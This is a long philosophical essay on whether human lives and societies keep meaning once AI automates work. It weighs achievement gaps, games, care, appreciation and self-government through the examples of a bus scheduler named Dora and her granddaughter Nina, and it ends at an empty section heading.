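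The same reasoning seems to apply to praise. Either the people who built the timetable system deserve some credit or nobody does, and the town has no duty to find someone to congratulate. But Dora wants to do something that would merit praise, and she isn't worried about praise going unclaimed. Tigard agrees that automation threatens achievement at work and that the threat calls for policies of the kind Danaher and Nyholm outline. His criticism is a good reason to drop the comparison with blame, but it does not reduce Dora's loss.

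### Trying to do what will happen anyway

On some theories, the meaning in a person's life depends more on what she intends than on what she brings about, so Dora may only need to try. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther argue that automation threatens intentions too. They assume that machines are superefficient, meaning much faster and more reliable than people at the work. This is a more modest assumption than superintelligence, and they think many AI systems already satisfy it.

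Knell and Rüther hold that an intention gives life meaning only if the person has, as far as she can tell, a realistic chance of success. Sisyphus may at first intend to leave his stone at the top of the hill, but once it has rolled down often enough, he can no longer rationally intend this. In a fully automated economy, they argue, nobody can rationally intend to contribute a valuable result at work. People then lose the chance to strive as well as to achieve, which they call a striving gap.

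Dora, who wants the buses to run on time, is like Sisyphus in that her trying makes no difference to the result, but she is almost certain to get what she wants, while he is certain to be disappointed. Let *p* be the probability that a result occurs if a person tries to bring it about, and *q* the probability that it occurs if she doesn't. Both are 0 for Sisyphus and close to 1 for Dora, so *p* − *q* is about 0 in each case. A rule that asks only for a realistic chance of success would therefore disqualify his intention and allow hers.

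If Knell and Rüther instead required that a person's effort make a difference to the result, they would rule out too much. A choir of eighty would sound the same if any one alto were missing, but each alto can still sensibly intend to contribute to the concert.

Their argument works better if Dora wants to contribute to the buses herself. If the depot has no use for human timetables, she will fail however hard she tries, and her position is like that of Sisyphus. Knell and Rüther describe the intention this way, so they are right about workplaces that exclude people altogether, but superefficiency alone doesn't exclude anyone. A baker who works more slowly and less reliably than a machine can still intend to feed her neighbours, and she will succeed if they eat her bread, though she can't claim that they would otherwise have gone without.

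Achievement and striving gaps are both kinds of meaningfulness gap, the broader term that Rüther and Nyholm introduced. In *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Rüther writes that people might also lose the experience of being absorbed in their work, or virtues such as empathy that they used to exercise in it.

He proposes four steps for judging such a gap. The first is to identify the task and the part of life it belongs to. The second is to say what kind of value has been lost, which depends on the theory of meaning one accepts. The third is to assess the extent of the loss by asking whether people keep a veto, how many people the loss affects, and whether it is permanent. The fourth is to weigh the loss against other values, such as health and safety. If Dora could still overrule the system's timetables, for example, her loss would be smaller at the third step,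 and the punctual buses would be weighed against it at the fourth.

The procedure discourages people from treating every automated chore as a catastrophe, which is one of Rüther's aims. But the last step, like the choice between homes and heritage, requires deciding how much one good counts against another, and the framework provides no way to do this. Rüther has also dropped the earlier condition that nothing equally meaningful replaces the lost task. By his 2025 definition, Dora has a meaningfulness gap even if she spends her free mornings on something better, in which case she might be right to welcome the gap.

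### Fleming and the alien

Scientists may seem to have the most to lose, since nobody can be the first to discover what a machine has already found. The philosopher Harvey Lederman compares research to polar exploration in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025). Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and was devastated, and nobody since has had the chance to get there first. If machines prove every new theorem before people do, nobody will be able to lead a life of discovery.

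Lederman finds this argument appealing but rejects it. He argues that if we learned an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse. Fleming relieved a great deal of human suffering, which the alien did not. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for their effects, including the discoverer's joy and understanding as well as the practical benefits.

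The example is convincing about being first but less so about discovery, because Fleming still found penicillin for himself. Suppose instead that he had followed a manual the alien left in his laboratory, and had saved just as many people. Most of us would admire him less as a scientist. If that reaction is right, finding something out has some value apart from being first and from the good that results. Researchers who get finished answers from machines are in much the same position as Fleming with the manual.

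The benefits of penicillin are also so large that they could hide a smaller value in the discovery itself, so a theorem with no practical use makes a better test. If an alien proved the theorem long ago, a woman who proves it today seems to have achieved just as much, which again supports Lederman on priority. But if she had copied the proof from the alien's notebook, she would have achieved very little, even if she understood every line and greatly enjoyed it.

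It matters more for Dora that the alien in the example kept penicillin to itself, so people still needed Fleming. If a machine had been about to find the drug on Thursday, Fleming's finding it on Monday would have helped only the patients who fell ill in between. The alien only means that Fleming wasn't first, while automation also takes away the need for him. Lederman can accept this, because he discusses the loss of needed work separately.

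### When nobody needs the work

Lederman thinks that service, unlike discovery, is good in itself. He defines service as work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, and thinks it makes life go better for nurses, bankers and everyone else who does it. In a post-instrumental world, nobody would need such work. Lederman agrees that this would be a loss, but denies that it would be one on balance.

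One of Lederman's reasons is that most work is fairly bad. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a widely shared post in praise of "lying flat", which for him meant reading philosophy and doing as he pleased. Although Danaher worries about achievement gaps, he also calls work "bad for most people most of the time" and would like to speed up its end. Lederman also thinks there is something narcissistic about regretting the end of disease because one can no longer be a hero.

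That is a good reason not to keep diseases going. But a retired fireman who is delighted that houses no longer burn down can still miss being useful without being narcissistic.

Lederman believes that goods such as the love of family and friends, and new works of art, would more than make up for the lost service. He may be right, but many of these goods exist already, and only an improvement in them can compensate for the loss. If Dora saw her sister every week when she was working and sees her more often now, only the extra visits can make up for losing her work. Lederman doesn't say how large he expects the improvement to be.

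Lederman does explain why someone might grieve over a change for the better. His wife's family comes from Val Camonica, an Italian valley whose dialects are dying out. The dialects have different words for boiled and dried chestnuts, and every hundred yards of the walk up to one village's summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to name the places. He thinks the loss is worth grieving, but even the old people don't wish to go back fifty years, to a time when they were less sure of a meal. He expects to feel similarly about work. So Dora's sadness can be reasonable even though the buses are punctual, and it doesn't mean the town made a mistake.

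### Why Dora can't just take up something else

Dora's friends will probably tell her that there is more to life than buses, and several philosophers agree. Mark Coeckelbergh remarks that if jobs were the only thing of value, we should smoke more, since illness creates jobs. Daniel Susskind suggests that people find meaning in work largely because they spend so much of their lives working, and that they could find it elsewhere if they spent their time differently. Danaher adds that many of the alternatives are better because people can pursue them without a boss.

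In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) replies to all three. He counts himself among the critics of the achievement-gap thesis and grants that people could in principle live meaningful lives without jobs, but he objects that a person's history limits which sources of meaning she can use.

Scripter distinguishes thin theories, on which meaning depends only on a person's attitudes, from thick theories, on which it comes from commitments, projects and an identity built up over time. On a thick theory, Dora can't simply decide to find her life's meaning in watercolours instead of timetables. Her twenty years at the depot may have made the change harder by leaving her with the wrong skills and no interest in painting. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem, since a source of meaning may exist without being available to a particular person.

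In a society that honours paid work, people who lose their jobs may come to see themselves as failures, and they also lose the organisations through which they used to contribute. A basic income replaces their wages, but it doesn't restore their self-respect or give them another way to contribute.

Scripter shows that other sources of meaning may fail to replace what a person has lost. He doesn't show how often this happens, and he accepts that some people will adapt easily. Thick theories can also be too generous. A man who has built his life around selling cigarettes to children also has a thick identity, and he loses it when the law stops him. Scripter notes that one could require the project to be valuable, and that seems wise.

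The speed of change matters a great deal to his argument. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack" and the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a trade, a "meaning wipe". He fears that AI could bring both at once. Suppose a trade stops hiring, and its workers are spread evenly in age from 25 to 65. If machines take over the jobs steadily over forty years, the workers can all stay until they retire, and nobody has to give up the work she built her life around. If the change takes ten years, only a quarter of the workers will have retired by the end, and if it takes five, only an eighth will have. The rest must leave mid-career.

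Slower automation would therefore spare many people in Dora's position, and Scripter has some sympathy for proposals to slow AI down. But passengers would have to wait longer for better buses, and patients for better treatment.

### Dora's granddaughter

Suppose that Dora's granddaughter Nina is born after the last job has gone. She has no career to grieve for and has never imagined herself scheduling buses. Lederman expects her generation to know how to live in such a world. Scripter restricts his argument to a transitional period in which many people still work. The losses he describes fall on people whose lives took shape around a job, so they would not affect Nina.

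The loss of achievement is different. If Danaher and Nyholm are right, Nina has fewer ways than Dora had to bring about something valuable, whether or not she minds. They warn that their argument may also apply outside work, so Nina's hobbies may not make up for the loss. A subjectivist will answer that missing something she never cared about can't make Nina's life less meaningful. An objectivist can reply that she may be missing something valuable without knowing it, like someone who grew up without music.

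Some achievement gaps hardly matter, even to an objectivist. In 1873 William Shanks calculated π to 707 digits by hand, though he made a mistake at the 527th. He later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers, which a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand. That seems right, but mathematicians still had plenty of other problems that required their work when machines took over the sums, and Nina would have none.

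The same difference weakens a comparison that optimists like to make. In a passage Lederman quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless. They would have been wrong, and the comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that Nina must feel as Dora does. A hunter might never have adjusted to farming, while his grandchildren found it normal. But people went hungry if his grandchildren failed to bring in the harvest, whereas Nina's neighbours will have enough to eat no matter what she does.

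## Proposals for purpose in a world where nothing needs doing

Philosophers have suggested quite a few ways Nina could spend her life when nobody needs anything from her. Machines will give her almost any result she asks for, and a better one than she could manage herself. So she needs something that is still worth doing herself, or something a machine can't do for her.

### Suits's grasshopper

Bernard Suits, whose definition of a game explains why climbers turn down helicopters, thought that people in Nina's position would play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defends the insect in Aesop's fable that idles all summer and starves in winter. Suits's Grasshopper would rather die than work, and spends his last days discussing with his disciples what life would be like if nobody had to work.

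The Grasshopper, the main character of Bernard Suits's book of that name, imagines a utopia in which machines produce whatever people want, and he asks which activities would still be worth doing. People wouldn't work, because there would be nothing left to make. They wouldn't help one another, because nobody would be in difficulty, and scientists would already have discovered everything. He even thinks there would be no art, because art takes its subject matter from people's hopes and frustrations. He concludes that only games would remain, because players create their own difficulties by ruling out the easy way.

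Much of what he has ruled out can then return as a game. One inhabitant, John Striver, is bored and wants to build a house, although he could have one instantly. If he refuses the quick method because he enjoys carpentry, he is playing a game of house-building. Another inhabitant would rather work out a scientific result than look it up, like someone who does a crossword without turning to the answers. On this view, Nina could draw up bus timetables as her grandmother did, as long as she treated it as a game.

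A perfect machine can't spoil the purpose people find in games, since it can't do their playing for them. But Suits himself questions whether people could live on games alone. In a vision near the end of his book, the inhabitants of his utopia discover that they have only been playing games, and many of them decide that such lives are not worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than the machines' houses and that old scientific problems need solving again, and they finally outlaw the machines.

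Climbers are content to climb without believing that anyone needs them to reach the summit. But they also have jobs and families, so their contentment is weak evidence about whether games like climbing could fill a whole life.

### Danaher's two utopias

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher considers two ways people might still find meaning once machines do the work. One is to become cyborgs, so that they could keep up with the machines. With the right implants, Dora could go back to running the buses, which would close the achievement gap directly. Danaher still finds this unattractive, mainly because people who could keep up would have to go on working, and he wants automation to free them from that. He also worries about the safety of the procedures, about people becoming enslaved to the technology, and about what would happen to moral values if people could easily replace parts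 of their bodies. Dora would presumably also need new implants whenever the machines improved.

Danaher prefers a utopia of games, which he defines by three conditions. The stakes are trivial, meaning that no one's survival depends on the games and they contribute nothing of great value to the world. The players know this. The utopia also doesn't depend on any particular technology, so the games could be chess or football as well as computer simulations. He argues that people in such a world could still plan and make decisions, develop virtues such as courage and fair play, and show ingenuity. They would have to accept that their actions no longer make much difference outside the game.

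Knell and Rüther think this gives up what Danaher set out to save. By his own account, an achievement needs an objectively valuable result, but under the triviality condition games produce little of value, so the achievement gap stays open in his utopia. The striving gap stays open too, because under the knowledge condition players know that the stakes are trivial and can't rationally aim to produce something important. Knell and Rüther agree that courage and ingenuity make a life go well, but they count that as flourishing, which Danaher distinguishes from meaning earlier in the book.

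Knell and Rüther also imagine a kinder version of Sisyphus's punishment, in which the stone rolls down a million times but stays at the top after the next attempt. Sisyphus now has an achievable goal and an artificial obstacle, so his task seems to fit Danaher's account of a game. It would also be a colossal feat, taking more than 2,700 years at one attempt a day. Knell and Rüther doubt that any of this makes the task meaningful.

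Sisyphus's task isn't quite a game in Suits's sense, because players accept the obstacle willingly and the gods forced this one on him. Even if he volunteered, it would be a terrible game, with no decisions to make, little skill to acquire after the first few weeks and nobody to play against. A million rounds of noughts and crosses would be just as bleak, but nobody would judge chess by them. The example shows that a reachable goal and an obstacle are not enough for meaning, but it leaves open whether skill, beauty or good company could supply what is missing.

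Knell and Rüther's point about consistency is harder for Danaher to answer. He could appeal to the view he shares with Nyholm that even winning at Go can be an achievement. But the more easily games count as achievements, the less people lose when machines take over their jobs, and the less reason there is to worry about that change.

### What Bostrom thinks would be left

Games play a smaller part in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*. He considers the loss of jobs alone a relatively superficial problem, and for it he recommends a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy such things as conversation, nature, sport and the arts. In the post-instrumental condition, where other practical reasons to act have gone too, he expects human nature to be fully malleable, so that people could change what they enjoy and how much they enjoy it.

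Pleasure would therefore be easy to get. Astral Codex Ten describes a walk in the woods at sunrise that combines the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. The same technology could make people feel that their lives were full of meaning, so they need not be bored or feel empty. The remaining worry is that these feelings would be unwarranted. The review presents the rest of Bostrom's proposals as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas about what counts as cheating.

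Someone who thinks that induced bliss is cheating could take an interest in real things instead. She could read great books for ever, with her brain altered to give her a great critic's judgement, or contemplate scientific truths that others have discovered. If she ran out, Bostrom suggests, she could adjust her standards of what is interesting so that she noticed ever finer distinctions. But this makes interest suspiciously easy to come by. Sisyphus could learn to find each descent of his stone interesting in the same way, which again raises the question of whether the gods had done him a favour.

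Pleasure doesn't wear out in the same way. Bostrom remarks that a reader might find nothing new in Shakespeare after a few decades, but that her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as the one she drank a century earlier.

Fulfilment, in one common sense, means exercising one's abilities, which is different from enjoyment or interest. A person could enjoy her tea and find her book interesting without using most of her talents. Bostrom expects enhanced people to make full use of their intellectual, emotional and aesthetic capacities, partly because AI systems could design tasks and challenges for them. He calls people's aims in such tasks "artificial purpose".

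Meaning is harder to secure. Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of the subject, holds that a crucial part of a meaningful life is being oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that people in his utopia would lack this. But he argues that they could still love and appreciate the good things around them, which would be more plentiful than they are now, and he asks why that shouldn't be enough. His own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", allows a life to be meaningful without producing anything good. Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory systematically against its rivals, so readers who agree with Metz have little reason to change their minds.

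### Could sport survive?

Astral Codex Ten doubts that even sport, which Bostrom relies on, would still give people purpose. How much a weightlifter can lift depends largely on her biology and training. People find the sport exciting partly because nobody fully understands either, so an unknown may turn out to have a hidden talent. If a computer could read lifters' genes, prescribe the perfect training and predict exactly how much each would lift in two years, only a handful of people with ideal genes would compete, and a session missed for a funeral could decide the result. Football would stay unpredictable for longer because gusts of wind are hard to predict, but if people could buy robot bodies, the richest player would buy the best one.

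This is a serious problem for people who compete to find out who is best, but less so for what Nguyen calls striving play, in which people play for the sake of the struggle. Many amateur runners, for example, run marathons even though they already know their finishing time to within a few minutes.

The review is more enthusiastic about an idea Bostrom mentions only briefly, zones where people have suspended utopia. A climber who feels that Everest doesn't count without a risk of death could climb it where machines couldn't rescue her. If she fell into a crevasse, she would die, unless she had arranged a safe word to use if she changed her mind. People would then have to decide whether to allow zones without a safe word. The review suggests that politics could be a source of purpose in utopia because questions like this would still be open, and it notes that Bostrom barely discusses politics.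 This is a good suggestion, but an AI system might well answer those questions better too, so politics would give people purpose only if they wanted to settle them for themselves.

### Acts that need a human being

Some people will feel that even a dangerous climb is cheating because it does no one else any good. For them, Bostrom looks for cases where one person can still make a difference to another. Suppose Bo pledges to be sad unless Nina climbs Everest, and has his brain altered if he can't keep the pledge unaided. Nina can now save Bo from sadness by making the climb. Bo benefits too, because he has made a difference to her life by giving her a purpose.

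Astral Codex Ten finds this a little gimmicky. The obvious way to help Bo is to talk him out of it. Nina also knows that he took on the sadness so that she could relieve it. A fireman would not feel very useful if he learned that his neighbours were lighting fires to keep him busy. The review gives a more natural version, a sporting contest that matters to the player's community, such as the World Cup. The supporters want their team to win, and they didn't start wanting it as a favour to the players.

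Rituals may be Bostrom's best case. A robot can't fast on a believer's behalf at Yom Kippur or go to church for her at Easter. People without a religion might honour their ancestors. If Nina's grandmother Dora wanted her descendants to remember her, a machine can't fulfil that wish, however accurately it remembers her, because it isn't a descendant. Dora's wish specifies who is to carry it out, and unlike Bo, she did not adopt it to keep anybody occupied.

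Religious ritual is weak as a general solution because it depends on the religion. Astral Codex Ten imagines that extremely intelligent people work out which religion, if any, is true. The rituals lose their original point if none is. If one is true and everyone knows exactly what each act of worship accomplishes, going to church might feel like filling in a tax return. Honouring a grandmother doesn't have this problem, but it would take up little of a person's time.

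Raising children would fill many weeks, so it matters a great deal whether it belongs on this list. Bostrom suspects that it doesn't, since a robot might teach a child to read better than a parent could and would never snap at her. Lederman calls this a hard question, but replies that the needs involved in care are often small, unlike deadly diseases, and that the value people get from helping each other might outweigh the drawback of doing it less well than robots.

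His reply is more convincing for some parts of the job than for others. If the child has a fever, it matters very little who finds the right dose. If she wants her father to read the bedtime story, a robot with a better voice is no substitute, and the father is in the same position as Dora's descendants. But a child raised by a robot from birth might never want her father to read to her. Her wish for him can't be his whole reason for raising her, because raising her would create the wish. He has to claim that having a parent she needs in this way is good for the child, or for the parent, and that this makes up for the occasional lost temper. Most parents would probably make that claim without hesitation. It gets harder to defend as the robot improves, at least if being loved by a robot could be as good for a child as being loved by her father.

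### Appreciating what others have done

Knell and Rüther look for meaning in what they call the good, the true and the beautiful, without requiring people to become cyborgs or devote themselves to play. For the true and the beautiful, they propose that people can find meaning by understanding scientific knowledge and works of art they did not produce themselves. Nina could study evolution simply to understand how it works, or learn to follow the music in a late Beethoven quartet.

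There is a practical argument for spending free time reading rather than doing amateur research or making art. If everyone with free time published research, nobody could keep up with the work in their own field, and the search for truth would suffer. If everyone painted, hardly any paintings would be seen. Reading has no such limit, because a million people can enjoy the same novel.

AI also threatens appreciation less than it threatens most other purposes. A machine can supply the symphony and even the musical education, but it can't understand the music in Nina's place. Lederman similarly thinks it is plausibly good in itself to understand some truths, such as those about mathematics or the nature of our existence, even if something else discovered them first. He thinks we would also still need to weigh philosophical arguments and make up our own minds about them. But he admits that he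 was trained to produce knowledge rather than acquire it, and he finds little personal consolation in the idea.

Susan Wolf raises the main objection, that merely taking in works of art is too passive to give a life meaning. Knell and Rüther reply that understanding a difficult theory takes real effort, and that modern Western culture, with its Protestant inheritance, may overrate striving. They appeal to the older ideal of a contemplative life. They also expect most people to agree that studying a science is more meaningful than doing trivial things in a virtual world. This seems right if the alternative is popping digital balloons, but it is less obvious if the alternative is chess.

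Their answer shows that appreciation can be active, but Wolf's supporters might also want Nina to do something for the things she values, and the Beethoven quartet is unchanged when she finishes it. Knell and Rüther acknowledge that they haven't settled whether appreciation gives a life as much meaning as producing things, or less.

### Looking after each other

Knell and Rüther propose more care work as a way for people to pursue the good. They assume that people will still be better than AI systems at nursing, teaching, therapy and looking after children, because they see no solid evidence that a machine could be conscious or feel empathy. Automation elsewhere would make society rich enough to pay for far more of this work. Governments could then divide it into small part-time jobs and train everyone who wanted one. Good teaching would also help people appreciate art and science.

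People need only a limited amount of care, as Knell and Rüther recognise. If 10,000 adults shared the care of 1,000 people who each wanted twenty hours of help or company a week, each adult would provide two hours a week. Those two hours may matter a great deal to someone who spends them with a lonely neighbour, but she still has the rest of the week to fill. This is partly why Knell and Rüther combine care with appreciation. They accept that people with no gift for care and no interest in art or science would find less meaning than everyone else.

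The proposal is also less ambitious than it looks, because it denies that machines could do everything. In Bostrom's scenario the robots are better nurses. Knell and Rüther could answer that a machine without feelings can change a dressing perfectly but cannot keep someone company. Whether that answer works depends on what the patient wants. A machine may do better if she only wants someone to listen patiently to her stories, but an unfeeling machine won't do if she wants a visitor who chose to come and could have been elsewhere. So some visiting might survive even if machines take over the medical side of care, though it might not if machines had feelings and could choose.

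It is also awkward to provide care partly to give carers a purpose. A patient who suspects that she is someone's mini-job may prefer the robot. Elster's point about by-products applies, since carers may find meaning in their work by attending to the patient, but may only tire her if they come looking for meaning.

### Making oneself

Lederman accepts that games could become "the backbone of purpose", but he prefers to call them artificial projects, because the term also has to cover expeditions to the South Pole. People might one day climb Olympus Mons on Mars, which is more than twice as tall as Everest. But he thinks people would also have one real purpose, making themselves who they are, which he calls the one job that no machine can take away. He treats a person's character as a kind of artwork that includes her wardrobe, her tattoos and her particular kinds of patience, humour and rage.

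A machine could certainly help Nina shape her character. In a world where human nature is malleable, she could ask to become more patient within days, or ask which of ten thousand possible personalities would suit her best. She would still make the final choice, as a client does with an architect, but it is much less clear that she would still be the artist. Lederman could say that she is free to refuse the help, but she would then be treating her character, which was supposed to be a real project, as another artificial one.

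A reader who commented on Lederman's essay raised a different objection, that people partly become themselves by facing real challenges. Lederman replied that rock climbing and reading novels are part of who he is, though he doesn't climb especially well and will never write a novel. They probably are, but it is harder to see how someone would become loyal or brave on behalf of others if nobody ever needed her to be. Character also seems to be partly a by-product in Elster's sense. People acquire much of it while attending to something else, and they seldom become interesting by working hard at it.

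Some of this criticism does not refute Lederman's claim, which is only that creating a character could give some people something more to live for. The same reader thought that most people would fail to find real meaning without objectives beyond games, and that only someone who mixed mainly with academics could believe otherwise. Lederman answered that academics are probably worse than most people at enjoying hobbies, because they love their jobs so much.

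### What the heads of AI companies expect

The people building AI tend to think the problem will resolve itself. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, accepts that future jobs may look as fake to us as ours would to a subsistence farmer, but in a passage Lederman quotes, he has no doubt that they will feel "incredibly important and satisfying" to the people doing them. Dario Amodei's comparison with hunter-gatherers makes much the same point. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that people don't have to be the best in the world at something to find purpose in it, and that society needs to break the link between creating economic value and having a sense of worth. He also warns that people may handle this transition badly.

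Amodei is right that few people need to be the best. A village choir keeps singing even though Vienna has a better one. But the village choir can sing at a local wedding where the Vienna choir won't, whereas in Nina's world better singers are always available.

Altman's comparison is weaker than it sounds. The farmer might call a hospital scheduler's job fake because he can't see how it helps anyone, but he would be wrong, since patients would miss their operations if she stopped turning up. In a post-instrumental world he would be right, because the jobs really wouldn't help anyone. Altman predicts only that they will feel important. That may well be true, but stone-rolling also felt important to Sisyphus after the injection.

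Brennan (2026), in *Blahtopias*, worries about AI futures that are "kind of blah" rather than horrible, and quotes the writer Clara Collier on the duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV. On Collier's account, Saint-Simon lived amid operas and masques at the most brilliant court in Europe, but spent most of his life litigating matters such as which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and who could wear a particular piece of headgear in front of dukes. He also despised the king, partly for letting talented commoners govern the country. Saint-Simon easily passes Altman's test, because these disputes were incredibly important to him, but his case doesn't show how most people would behave if machines governed the country.

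### Contributing and being occupied

Every proposal so far gives Nina something to do, but the most persistent complaint about them is that people want to be useful. Lederman explains that Karl Marx, in his notebooks of 1844, described how people who produce things that others need come to recognise the other in themselves, and through that recognition fully realise their human nature. If he was right, people in a utopia without needed work could not become fully human, even if they had other worthwhile things to do.

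Bostrom faced a more everyday version of the complaint in 2026, after he appeared on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*. Asked about a world without work, he pointed to people who already live that way. He said that young children have good lives playing with their friends, and that retired people with money and good health travel, play golf and see their grandchildren. One critic replied that this was a utopia of freeloaders. The critic argued that children play because adults are working for them, that those children will work when they grow up, and that retired people have already done their share. The critic also held that nothing in life has value unless people have earned it.

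The last claim is too strong, because some good things, such as a sunset or a mother's love for her baby, are not earned. The charge of freeloading also seems misplaced. When one member of a household never washes up, the others have to wash more plates. If a machine washes them all and cannot suffer from it, nobody has more work because Nina is playing golf. Her golf would be unfair only if some people were still working to keep the rest at leisure.

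Still, the critic is right that Bostrom chose convenient examples. The grandparents who see their grandchildren often collect them from school so that the parents don't have to leave work early. They are useful as well as occupied, and they might enjoy golf less if it were all they had. Bostrom grants part of this in Watson's interview *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*. He observes that many people base their self-esteem on contributing something or taking care of others, and says they would lose their ability to do so if AI surpassed people in every field.

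A defender of utopia can reply that a contribution doesn't have to be necessary. A guest who brings a cake to a party has contributed something, even if there was already plenty to eat. That is true, and it suggests that much everyday generosity would continue. But bringing the cake might seem an empty gesture if no gift were ever needed. Lederman's preferred reply is that the desire to be needed reflects how he and Marx were brought up, and that later generations may not share it. If so, they may be happy to bring cakes that nobody needs. This reply would not satisfy an objectivist who thinks that being of real use makes a life better whether or not anyone wants to be useful.

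Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (a sudden turn of events that averts disaster), is more relaxed about the loss. He points out that particular meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them. He thinks work is meaningful for only a minority, while many others enjoy the company at work but find the tasks tedious. After AI has solved our practical problems, he suggests, we could keep the company without the tasks, perhaps by living in a much improved version of a village. He anticipates the complaint that village life is constricted and repetitive.

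A harder problem is that the tasks may have been what brought people together. People in Sellero, the Alpine village where Lederman stays with his wife's parents, used to do their laundry in the public fountains, and he writes that some grieve for the gossip there now that everyone has a washing machine. They went because they had laundry to do, and they met their neighbours there, including ones they would never have invited to lunch. Chapman's village would need some other reason for the same people to meet every week, and a choir might provide one if enough of them could sing.

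## Whether a society can find meaning in a history it does not direct

Nina can join a choir whatever the AI system does with the town. But the dissenters complained that the town was no longer their own work, and a good hobby wouldn't fix that. The people of a whole country could make the same complaint. If AI systems decide what the country builds, which diseases it tackles first and how it deals with its neighbours, its people may live very well and still feel that they have no part in making its history.

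People in a society run by AI might have lost control over decisions, a part in common projects, or an understanding of what the machines are doing on their behalf. People can have one of these without the others. During the Second World War, hundreds of young women at Bletchley Park and its outstations operated machines that helped break German codes. Most had no say in the war and never learned what the messages contained, but they had a part in winning it. A well-read Luxembourger during the Cold War understood much of what was happening, although she had almost no influence on it and little part in it.

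### Good government by foreigners

The usual argument that control matters apart from its results uses the example of colonialism. Even if a colony's rulers kept the peace, built schools and punished their own officials for taking bribes, as defenders of empire claimed, most people today would say that the inhabitants had a legitimate complaint, because foreigners were governing them. If that is right, self-government has value beyond its results.

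*Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* makes a similar point about a benevolent monarch, who might consider his subjects' interests and let them make their case, but they would still have no power over what he decides. The residents would likewise have no power over the decisions of an AI system that consulted them about everything and then did what it thought best.

Philosophers disagree about what the complaint against colonial rule is. One explanation is that colonial states governed unjustly, but the imaginary colony is governed justly. Stilz, in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, appeals instead to people's "maker" interests in taking part in shared political projects that they value. She thinks these interests may also justify autonomy for indigenous peoples, or greater independence for Scotland or Quebec. Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* that colonialism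 is wrong because it is a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. Stilz's explanation fits the town fairly well, since residents who want to make a town themselves lose the chance whether a foreigner or a machine plans it. Ypi's fits less well, because an AI system isn't a people dominating another people, though its owners might be.

Unlike colonised peoples, the residents also voted for the handover. Their case is closer to Newfoundland's. In 1933 its legislature, facing bankruptcy, voted to give up self-government, and from 1934 a governor and six commissioners appointed by London ran the country. In a 1948 referendum, only about 14% of voters wanted to keep the commission. The rest voted for independence or for joining Canada, either of which would bring back an elected legislature. The result is some evidence that people dislike being governed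 by appointed experts, though many of these voters were probably thinking about Canadian family allowances, and the commissioners were not superhuman planners.

John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company and defended British rule in India, made a good case against benevolent despotism. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagines "one man of superhuman mental activity" managing everything for a passive people, and asks what sort of human beings would develop under him. This is still an argument from results, since Mill thinks self-government improves people's characters. An engineer could add character to the system's targets, though character may be one of Elster's by-products, which can't be brought about deliberately.

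On the pure results view, self-government matters only because it tends to produce better laws, richer countries or better citizens. Defenders of this view can explain away our reaction to the benign colony. Nobody has ever seen one, and we have excellent reasons to distrust anyone who promises to run one. We may therefore be reacting to the danger of abuse, which we can't quite put out of our minds even though the example excludes it.

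Friedman, in *Is There a Right of Self-Determination*, concludes only that independence does not obviously bring better results. He notes that India's economy grew by 0.55% a year from 1850 to 1947 and by 1% a year in the first three decades after independence. But world growth rose from about 1.6% to about 4.6%, so India's growth fell from a third of the world's rate to little more than a fifth. He also notes that South Africa introduced apartheid in 1948, after becoming fully independent of Britain in 1931. This is evidence against independence more than against self-government, because most South Africans had no vote. Many people who accepted Friedman's figures would still think India was right to want the British out, and they need some reason besides growth.

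### A master who never interferes

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit considers a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes. The master never interferes, but he could at any moment, so the slave has good reason to keep him in a pleasant mood. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree because, on his view, freedom requires that nobody has the power to interfere with a person's choices at will.

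The town's system is not a master in this sense, because the residents can dismiss it. If they lost that power and the system carried on exactly as before, Pettit would say that they had become less free, even though their daily lives had not changed.

Critics reply that the slave's trouble is just the risk that his master will mistreat him, so he would have nothing to fear if that risk were really zero. The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that a large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on anybody, so if the mere ability to interfere makes people unfree, everyone is always unfree. Pettit's supporters can say that a crowd that hasn't organised itself is not yet anybody's master, but that answer would not excuse an AI system, which is already organised.

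Pettit's argument gives the residents a strong reason to keep the power of dismissal, but much less reason to want their planning meetings back. A freed slave is no longer at his master's mercy, but being free doesn't mean that he has shaped anything.

Danaher worries about rule by algorithm, which he calls algocracy. He accepts that algorithms may make better public decisions than people do, but he thinks the legitimacy of a public decision also depends on whether the people subject to it can take part in the process and understand it. Suppose a resident objects to a new bus lane that an algorithm chose on the basis of forty million simulated journeys. She can speak at the hearing, but nobody there can tell whether her objection is sound. Danaher considers remedies such as human review and enhanced human minds, and finds limits to all of them.

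People already live under rules they can't understand. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but economists outside the bank can, and they complain in public when they think it has made a mistake. The residents would be in a worse position if no human could understand the decisions that govern them well enough to criticise them publicly.

### How much did they direct before?

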